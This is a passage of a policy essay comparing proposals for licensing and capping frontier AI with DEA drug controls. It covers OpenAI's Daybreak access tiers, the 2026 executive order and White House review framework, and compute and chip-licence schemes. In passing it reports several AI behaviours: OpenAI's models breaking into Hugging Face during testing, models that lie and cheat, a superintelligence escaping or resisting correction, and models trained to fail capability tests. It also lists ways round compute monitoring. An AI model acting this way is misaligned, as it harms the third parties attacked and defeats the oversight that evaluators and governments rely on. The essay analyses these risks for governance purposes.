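| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
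| Daybreak Red with a further approval | Businesses that OpenAI has cleared for the specific model | GPT-6 Cyber |

An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. A passkey saved on a phone does not count. The identity check includes government ID and the kind of customer screening banks do, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The programme isn't available in every region. A business using GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved.

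Customers may use Daybreak only for defensive work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell it, build it into a product for their own customers or let outsiders use it, which amounts to a rule against diversion. Even a large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

Software also monitors what customers do. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, automated filters check answers about cybersecurity and biology as the model writes them. In riskier cases, the system can pause while a larger model reads the conversation, and then withhold the answer. A flagged request can also lead OpenAI to review the customer's other conversations.

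A customer who turns off the required security settings can lose access and must then verify their identity again and reapply. OpenAI warns that its support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

### Where the comparison with prescriptions breaks down

Access control could work better for AI than for drugs in one respect. A prescription record shows that a patient collected 60 tablets, but not whether the patient took or sold them. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can see every request and stop an answer halfway through. It can also help a customer read malicious software but refuse to help the same customer write it.

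But these programmes have no equivalent of the doctor, the independent professional the law puts between the seller and the user so that patients can't write their own prescriptions. A Daybreak customer describes their own purpose, and OpenAI makes the customer responsible for staying within it. A tester could therefore lie about having a bank's permission to attack its website. Signed permission from the bank, covering particular systems for a fixed period, would be closer to a prescription, and the developer would check it before the test began. Requiring this for every small task would be slow, but it would be reasonable for the most dangerous ones.

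Records of AI use are also harder to combine than opioid records. The state databases that the DEA uses can reveal a patient who gets opioids from several doctors, but AI seems to have no official equivalent. A criminal refused by OpenAI could apply to Anthropic, or give each company a harmless-looking part of the same job. Suspicious activity doesn't automatically reach a regulator either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says that Anthropic agreed in June to report malicious activity to the US government, but the Commerce Department set that condition for one company.

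Customer checks would also not have prevented the best-known AI break-in of 2026, which involved no customer. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models, they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An access licence would therefore have to cover a developer's own staff and experiments, much as the DEA's rules cover the cocaine inside Stepan's plant as well as the cocaine it sells.

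Another argument for licensing is that the supplier need not decide who gets access. Axios pointed out in June that AI companies were helping to choose which defenders got the best tools. Stepan doesn't decide which surgeons are fit to use cocaine. States license doctors, DEA registers them, and DEA normally has to give reasons and offer a hearing before it refuses or revokes a registration. An AI company that chooses its own customers has no such duty. It may be too generous because it wants the revenue, or too strict with a security firm that competes with it. It can also make mistakes. OpenAI, for example, found a technical fault in its identity checks, apologised, and removed access from the individuals affected until they reapplied.

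A company can choose a few hundred partners by hand, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, common rules and a public body to apply them look more attractive. DEA already registers doctors and pharmacies on that scale, so the paperwork is feasible. Writing the rules would be harder, because medicine had licences and standards long before Congress passed the CSA, while most professional software testers have neither.

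### The executive order of 2 June

The federal government took a first step towards deciding on access itself in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a process, which White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out:

1. Officials design classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
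2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of essential services.

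The order counts the 30 days back from the release to other trusted partners, not from public release as news reports have often said, so the public could wait longer.

The tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process, even though Anthropic and OpenAI restrict both kinds of help. The order is also meant to get covered models to organisations that could not easily obtain them on their own, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This resembles the DEA's duty to ensure an adequate supply of controlled drugs as well as prevent their diversion.

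The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

In late June, before the process was ready, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

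OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and thought it might have to stage the release, but it hadn't expected officials to approve customers one by one.

Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds like a courtesy. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to The Information. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman was explaining to employees why they couldn't sell the model and had less reason to be diplomatic.

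The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested GPT-5.6 further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had cleared the model for wide release, and OpenAI released it the next day, ending a 13-day restriction. OpenAI had accepted the restriction as a short-term step but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default," partly because it keeps the best tools from defenders.

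Limited official approval can be quick. Stepan's unopposed import registration took ten weeks, while Johnson Matthey's took more than three years. But in OpenAI's case the government was dealing with one model, and the company could afford to send its experts to Washington, so a small developer might wait longer.

### The August framework

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official said that officials had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington the next day to review it.

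The White House planned to give the details of its AI framework only to companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders couldn't tell who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

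It makes sense to classify the tests and thresholds, because developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might also teach attackers something. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself isn't classified, so these risks don't explain why it is secret. The DEA keeps companies' sales data confidential but publishes the factors it considers and the quotas it sets. The White House could similarly publish its time limits, the officials responsible and how to contest a decision.

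The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The article adds that open models don't yet match the best American ones. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that presidential advisers told companies at a closed-door White House meeting that the government would not test such models for now.

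The exemption removes the check where a mistake would be hardest to correct, because a developer can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded. It is understandable if open models are much weaker, but it may soon be out of date. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, a window that opened this December, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

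By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House hadn't done so by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments.

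In between, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the administration's separate voluntary accord of 29 September, which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Is it a licence in all but name?

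Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly described it to Gao as a system of "soft compliance," in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

The administration can point out that the order requires nobody to submit a model and sets no penalty for withholding one. OpenAI also described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But only two weeks before OpenAI agreed, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. A company is less free to refuse a request when the government has just shown what it can order instead.

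The two events are consistent with the order, though some critics imply otherwise. Its denial that it creates a licence covers only what that section authorises, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. The promise of no licence is therefore true but offers less protection than it seems to, since officials can ask for a delay under the order and impose one under export law.

*OPEC for Tokens?*, from the economics newsletter divergentcompute, goes further and compares the review to an oil cartel's production quota. It argues that slowing new models keeps up the price of existing ones, and that a 30-day review is trivial for a company with a Washington office but "a wall for a small lab." As evidence, it says the price of a given level of AI ability used to fall about fiftyfold a year but had fallen only about 6 percent so far in 2026. Most of that slowdown must have come before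 June, when there was not yet a review to cause it, and the newsletter itself lists other possible causes. A delay is also a weak quota, because after 9 July OpenAI could sell as much use of GPT-5.6 as its computers could handle.

The newsletter suggested a fair test of whether big companies would benefit: whether the rules would bind them as firmly as everyone else. Under the reported terms, the rules bind big companies more firmly, because their cheaper open-weight rivals are exempt. But Stan reports that the big companies have seen the rules and open-source developers mostly haven't, which suggests the big companies have an advantage. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily plan for it or know whether the exemption will last.

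The arrangement probably works as an access licence for the few companies with the strongest closed models, but calling it a licence for other developers is an exaggeration. The government decided which customers could use GPT-5.6 and when everyone else could have it, and no leading developer is publicly known to have refused such a request.

The voluntary label also weakens the legal position of the companies it is meant to reassure. A doctor whom the DEA turns down knows the legal test and can contest the decision. The order expressly gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, and a company that has agreed to a request may have no formal decision to challenge. Gao describes a letter to the White House in which five Democratic senators asked for clear, public rules in place of changing instructions. Congress could provide them by specifying which agency decides, how long it has,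 which abilities count as dangerous and on what grounds a customer can be refused. Such a law would openly create a licence, and it would give OpenAI more protection than it had in June.

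## The case against any licensed supplier

Some people would oppose an AI licence however well Congress wrote it. Advocates of open development expect licences to fail, and to leave society less prepared when dangerous AI spreads. People who want to prohibit the most powerful AI think it would be dangerous in anybody's hands, including a licensed developer's.

### Why licences might fail

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan first argued that licensing would be hard to enforce. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. But training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. Falcon, one of the best open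 language models of 2023, was trained on 384 specialised chips over 60 days. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost at under $1 million, though the cloud prices they cite imply about $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Many companies could afford even the higher figure.

As costs fall, the government has to watch ever smaller data centres, until there are too many to police. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that licensing only the largest models would "at most, buy a few years of time." By 2026 they expected it to buy less time, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* they put the gap between the strongest models and publicly available ones at a few months.

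Kapoor and Narayanan also argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that licences create new dangers, a problem they call "brittleness". When thousands of apps run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If every employer used the same screening model, a job applicant could be rejected everywhere. If only a few companies could build advanced models, only their employees would have the access that some safety research needs. And a government that relied on licences might have few other defences if someone stole a model's weights.

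### Strengthening society's defences

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather the government invested in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is cybersecurity. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find its flaws, have been better at this than people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they used the same tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, including AI-assisted testing and rewards for people who report flaws.

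For biological weapons, opponents of licensing would focus controls on the steps after an AI model gives its advice. A terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Drug law works in much the same way. The DEA controls coca leaf, not the chemistry textbooks that explain how to extract cocaine from it. This argument for openness is good in biology but weaker in hacking, where the attacker may need only a computer.

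Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a bad period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They accept that restricting the strongest models might help in the short run, so they have no fundamental objection to a programme like Project Glasswing, which gives defenders a head start. They disagree with supporters of licensing mainly about how long that head start can last.

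Resilience also depends on many agencies, companies and local bodies acting, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government has done little so far. Congress should compare licences with the defences it is likely to pay for, which may be much weaker than those Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

Most of their measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like. The important exception they name is releasing open models and spreading powerful AI widely, which could make it harder to control a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but a change of course might come too late because nobody can recall published weights.

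### Competition and the rule of law

Companies that publish their models' weights say that wide access improves security, because outside researchers can look for flaws, and competition, because customers don't depend on one supplier. These companies also have a commercial interest in openness. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) notes that Meta built its corporate strategy around releasing its LLaMA models. Publishing weights also creates a security risk, because criminals can strip out a model's safeguards, often with little computing power. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged this but thought the benefits of open models probably still outweighed the added risk, though he said that could change.

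Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a broader argument for competition, which he calls a discovery process. Nobody knows in advance which designs and business models will work, so it is better for many companies to try different ones. MAGIC would rely entirely on its own researchers' choices. Thierer's argument depends on how dangerous the experiments are, because trial and error is a good way to learn when the errors are small but much less attractive if one failed experiment could kill millions of people.

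Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He says broadcasting licences gradually came to protect the licensees' business more than the public. Unlicensed stations also kept appearing, including one run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a transmitter. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" to follow from open models. Private copies of a model would be harder to catch than pirate stations, which reveal their location by broadcasting. He still wants AI regulated, by a new agency that would set standards for every provider, large or small.

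The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects to how the government has used its existing powers. The June export controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the order too complex to enforce selectively, so it shut the models down. According to Cato, the government gave only verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Cato calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than an open one, because the FDA at least has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks. An official with no such duty could punish a company for political reasons, which is particularly worrying when the company's product generates speech.

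This criticism applies to secret and unlimited discretion more than to licensing in general. The DEA, for example, had to defend its decision on Johnson Matthey in court. Cato itself asks Congress for a law with clear limits, although it opposes approval before release. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also written for Cato, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to push the new Congress towards a light-touch law.

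Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification: it acts on harm that has not yet happened, it restricts people who would not directly cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The order against Anthropic arguably had all three. A training licence that Congress created would have only the first two. DEA's control of cocaine is easier to justify, because people had known about the drug's harms for decades before Congress passed the CSA.

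### Rules without licences

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes existing laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose choosing whom to regulate based on the company rather than each model. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. Regulators treat banks similarly, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can endanger the rest.

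Regulating companies would address dangers that a rule about models might not cover. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or combine several small models into something more dangerous than any of them. The DEA uses both approaches, since it classifies drugs and also registers and inspects companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal sets out who must follow the rules but not what the rules should be. They could be as light as a requirement to publish test results or as strict as a nuclear plant's operating licence. The proposal also covers only developers that spend heavily. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" if much smaller developers could build models that helped people make biological weapons. They suggest investing heavily in society's defences.

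Ball's own paper proposes private certification. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that passed yearly audits would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It could still be sued over its own use of its models, so the scheme would presumably not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

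Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every developer it had certified. A careful company would therefore avoid a body that also certified careless ones. The threat is less convincing if all the leading developers use the same body, because the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits.

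Another option is to leave more to ordinary liability law, under which victims sue for injuries or damaged property. Courts can respond to harm that has already happened, so legislators don't have to guess what harm will occur. Ball thinks this could help regulate how people use AI, but shouldn't govern frontier development. He argues that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and that AI will be just as basic to the economy. People harmed by AI might also sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. By the estimates he cites, victims receive only about half of the money paid out in American injury lawsuits, compared with 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

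Liability law could be especially hard on open models. A developer that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions than one that publishes them, so Ball expects courts to hold the publisher responsible almost regardless of how careful it was. Lawsuits also work poorly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

### Why prohibitionists distrust a licensed developer

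The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until it is safe to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case and a draft treaty.

Developers don't write a model's goals by hand, and nobody can read its weights well enough to know what it will do in every new situation. Existing models sometimes lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. People can usually notice and correct a weak model's mistakes, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be able to prevent people from correcting it, so its developer might have to get the goals right the first time.

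A licence can require guards, tests and audits, but it cannot give a company knowledge that nobody has. The DEA could approve Johnson Matthey because its inspectors knew what a secure opium factory should look like. According to Scher and colleagues, no company or regulator knows how to make a superintelligence share human values. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that officials may misunderstand the problem and treat AI as a normal technology, an approach that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

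They reply that companies will not put an AI system in charge of important decisions until it has proved reliable on less important ones. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. The July break-in somewhat weakens their argument, because OpenAI's models did harm during testing, before anyone had put them in charge of anything important. The break-in still fell far short of a permanent loss of human control.

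### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, which amounts to a training licence for medium-sized models. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

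Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors into data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading chip of the early 2020s, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would take about two years to reach the banned level of computation but only a week to reach the level that requires approval. The chip limit would therefore enforce the ban much better than it would enforce the licensing requirement.

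The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²² a little over four years later and could escape monitoring. Kapoor and Narayanan use the same trend to argue against licensing. They conclude that governments should stop relying on limits, while Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must slow the research as well.

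Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that enforcement would require "increasingly draconian" measures, and the draft largely supports their prediction. Under the draft, governments would interview researchers to check that they were not working on forbidden topics. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse such powers, but consider it worse for a handful of people to control a superintelligence. Mark and Scher (2025) recognise in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the US Constitution would limit model licences and the classification of AI research.

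In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would give the government comprehensive control over advanced computing.

### Should MAGIC be exempt?

MAGIC would apply nearly the same ban to everybody except itself. Prohibitionists can object that this exemption fails at whatever level governments set the limit. MAGIC shouldn't train above the limit unless doing so is clearly safe, in which case other countries will want to do it too. Better security would keep thieves out, but it would not make the AI easier to control.

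*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium, borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The nuclear treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids the other members to acquire the weapons, while the chemical treaty bans the weapons for every member. MAGIC is closer to the nuclear treaty's arrangement, which countries without nuclear weapons have complained about for decades.

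MAGIC's supporters reasonably answer that its researchers would have to prove a design safe before making it more powerful. The exemption would do little harm if the researchers kept to that rule. But MAGIC would judge its own proofs, and members that had paid for it for years would want results.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Scher and colleagues say governments might lift their ban once alignment researchers had built a strong record over many years and a cautious, globally monitored project existed to do the work. So they might accept something like MAGIC at the end of a long halt, while Hausenloy and colleagues want to create it at the beginning.

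### A quota of zero

American drug law's version of a ban, a zero quota for drugs that DEA leaves off its yearly list, is not absolute. Even heroin has a small quota. A zero is often the default for a drug that nobody needs to make, and DEA can raise it if a researcher has a good reason.

Prohibitionists would not allow superintelligence even for laboratory research. A few grams of heroin in a locked cabinet can't harm people outside the building, but a superintelligence might escape or persuade someone to release it. If that is right, even a small research exemption would defeat the purpose of the ban.

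A zero quota in one country might not be enough. Nobody may produce coca leaf in the United States, for example, but Stepan can legally import it. Similarly, if the United States alone set its quota for superintelligence at zero, a foreign developer could still build one and endanger Americans.

### What evidence could settle

Each group accepts some of the assumptions behind licensing and denies others.

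| Assumption | Supporters of licensing | Advocates of openness | Prohibitionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can keep the strongest AI scarce for long enough to matter | Yes | No | Yes, if nearly every country takes part |
| Regulators can tell in advance what is safe enough | Yes, or they can learn to | Rarely | Not for a superintelligence |
| Society can recover from a serious mistake | Sometimes | Usually, with good defences | Not if a superintelligence escapes control |

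Evidence could narrow several of these disagreements:

- **How long a lead lasts.** Researchers could measure the time between a restricted model passing a hacking test and the first open model passing it.
- **Whether defenders use that time.** The number of flaws that Project Glasswing's partners repair before attackers get similar models would be a good test of resilience.
- **Whether testers can catch a deceptive model.** One team could train hidden goals into models, and independent testers could try to find them. Repeated success would support licensing, though it would not prove that the tests work on a superintelligence.
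- **Whether AI suddenly speeds up its own development.** Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the idea of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" a break of this kind occurs. Measurements of how much faster research goes when AI does more of it would therefore bear directly on his view.

People would still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anyone's freedom. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of human extinction is more than enough to justify restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that nobody has a sound basis for such a number. They compare the risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements ruled out an impact, and Kapoor and Narayanan hope research will do the same for catastrophic misalignment. But the astronomers had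 seven years to take measurements, while a government may have to decide whether to allow the next training run before the research is finished.

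## Can AI capability be measured and capped as drugs are?

A production quota limits how many patients can receive cocaine, but a quota of one new frontier model a year would not limit use in the same way. Anyone with a copy of that model and enough chips could run it.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

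Copying also makes mistakes harder to correct. If DEA sets the cocaine quota too high, it can lower it the following year while hospitals use up the surplus. If a regulator sets a training cap too high and somebody builds a dangerous model, lowering the cap won't remove that model. Ordering the developer to delete it may not help either. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and periodically saves more, so an inspector can't be sure that the developer has erased them all. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, concludes that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained at all.

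The use of AI does have some limits, because every answer takes chips and electricity. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that a typical request to a large model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. At OpenAI's 2.5 billion requests a day, that comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year. The largest known training run took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A regulator could therefore try to cap use as well as training.

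### Four things to count

| What to count | How to measure it | Who could check | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of chips × speed × time | Cloud companies, auditors | Splitting up a run; starting from an existing model |
| Running compute | Meters on chips, or records of requests | Companies that host models | Private copies; more efficient models |
| Chips | A register of serial numbers and locations | Chipmakers, inspectors | Smuggling; wiring together gaming chips |
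| Tested capability | Scores on set tests | Government or independent testers | Training a model to fail; adding tools after the test |

Most AI laws that set a threshold base it on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the FRONTIER Act's threshold would start at 10²⁶. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company keeps separate records to bill for the time. A developer that owns its data centre keeps its own records, and companies don't always track the exact total, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

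Even an honest developer may not know what compute to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model used to write its training material. A dishonest developer could spread a training run across many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a compute cap would rarely stop someone from modifying a model they already had.

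The essay Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on training compute together with a limit on how fast anyone may run a model. The speed limit could stop a company from running thousands of AI researchers at once. It would do less to stop someone from getting help to make a weapon, because a single useful answer might take no more computing than an ordinary one.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run. Fifteen rely on technology that major companies already use, but none was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Inspectors would also have to check huge numbers of small requests, many of them private, instead of a few large training jobs. A fixed computing allowance would support more model use each year, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone make running a model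 about three times more efficient annually.

Chips are the easiest of the four to count because they are physical objects. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how inspectors could check their locations remotely. Servers in known places would send a chip a coded question and time its reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. An owner could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and letting another chip answer for it. A register of chips would also show only what their owners could compute, not what they had computed.

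Tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they can't be run until a developer has at least begun training a model. The results also depend on what the testers choose to measure. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index of ability and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A cap of 165 would have stopped GPT-6 Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 did better on software engineering.

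### Chip licences that expire

The closest AI counterpart to a production quota is a licence that a chip enforces. O'Gara and colleagues call this "offline licensing". A regulator would issue a digital key that unlocked a chip for a set number of operations. After completing them, the chip would shut down or slow down until its owner obtained another key.

If each licence covered 10²¹ operations, a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would use one up in about eleven and a half days. A developer would need 100,000 licences for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the regulator could cap the run by issuing fewer.

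The chip would need a meter to count its work and a way to restrict it when the licence ran out. The meter could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. To prevent forgery, the regulator would sign each licence with a secret code that the chip could verify. Each licence would name one chip, so an owner couldn't use it on several, and carry a serial number, so the chip could reject old licences. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips.

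O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Chip security usually protects the owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. An owner might tamper with the meter, perhaps while the power is off. Nobody has shown how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips, or settled who should issue the licences. Companies are also producing large numbers of chips without these features, and redesigning the hardware could take years.

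Smaller licences would give the regulator closer control but require more frequent renewals, much as DEA's instalments make drug manufacturers apply several times a year.

The licence would cap an ingredient, as a procurement quota does, because developers use operations to make a model. A count of clock cycles alone wouldn't distinguish training a frontier model from forecasting the weather. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also metering other activity, such as traffic between chips, which could help identify large training runs.

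### Tradable permits

Some governments cap greenhouse gas emissions by issuing a limited number of permits and letting companies trade them. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a similar system for large training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute that high-stakes runs could use in a given period, and developers would buy and sell permits for it. DEA, by contrast, decides each firm's share itself.

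Christoph would also adjust the permits for risk. Suppose independent evaluators gave a careful developer a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one a multiplier of 2. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the careful developer would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ and the careless one for 2 × 10²⁶. Both would have a financial reason to improve their safeguards. But if every developer earned the 0.5 multiplier, together they could do twice as much training as the permits appeared to allow.

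Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that a regulator would struggle to define a high-stakes run. Developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on private companies. The European Union issued too many carbon permits at first, and their price crashed. It later tightened the cap, and the emissions covered by the cap have fallen by about 47 percent. An AI regulator might not be able to correct a loose cap this way, since tightening it would not remove a dangerous model that had already been trained.

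Bornstein and Bedi would instead cap the compute used to run AI models, mainly to save energy and help small companies. They leave out training because they think capping it would be unrealistic and would harm research. They would give companies free permits for this compute, since companies that had to buy them might move abroad.

In their model, a company chooses the amount of computing, x, that maximises

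−x⁻ᵏ − ax

Here a is the cost of each operation, and k determines how quickly the benefit of extra computing shrinks. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If permits trade at b per operation, the cost of each operation rises to a + b and the company does less computing. With k = 1 and permits that cost as much as the computing itself (b = a), it does about 29 percent less.

The model takes the permit price as given, but the scheme doesn't guarantee that permits would be scarce enough to have a price. A company's allowance would depend on how much computing it already did and on a benchmark for energy efficiency. If every company doubled its computing, the allowances would double too. The scheme is therefore more like a fuel-economy standard for cars than a DEA quota.

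Any limit that makes compute scarce encourages developers to get more out of each operation. Bornstein and Bedi welcome this and point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found cheaper ways to train and run models while American export controls limited its access to the best chips. But every such improvement also weakens a cap meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach.

### How quickly a training cap wears out

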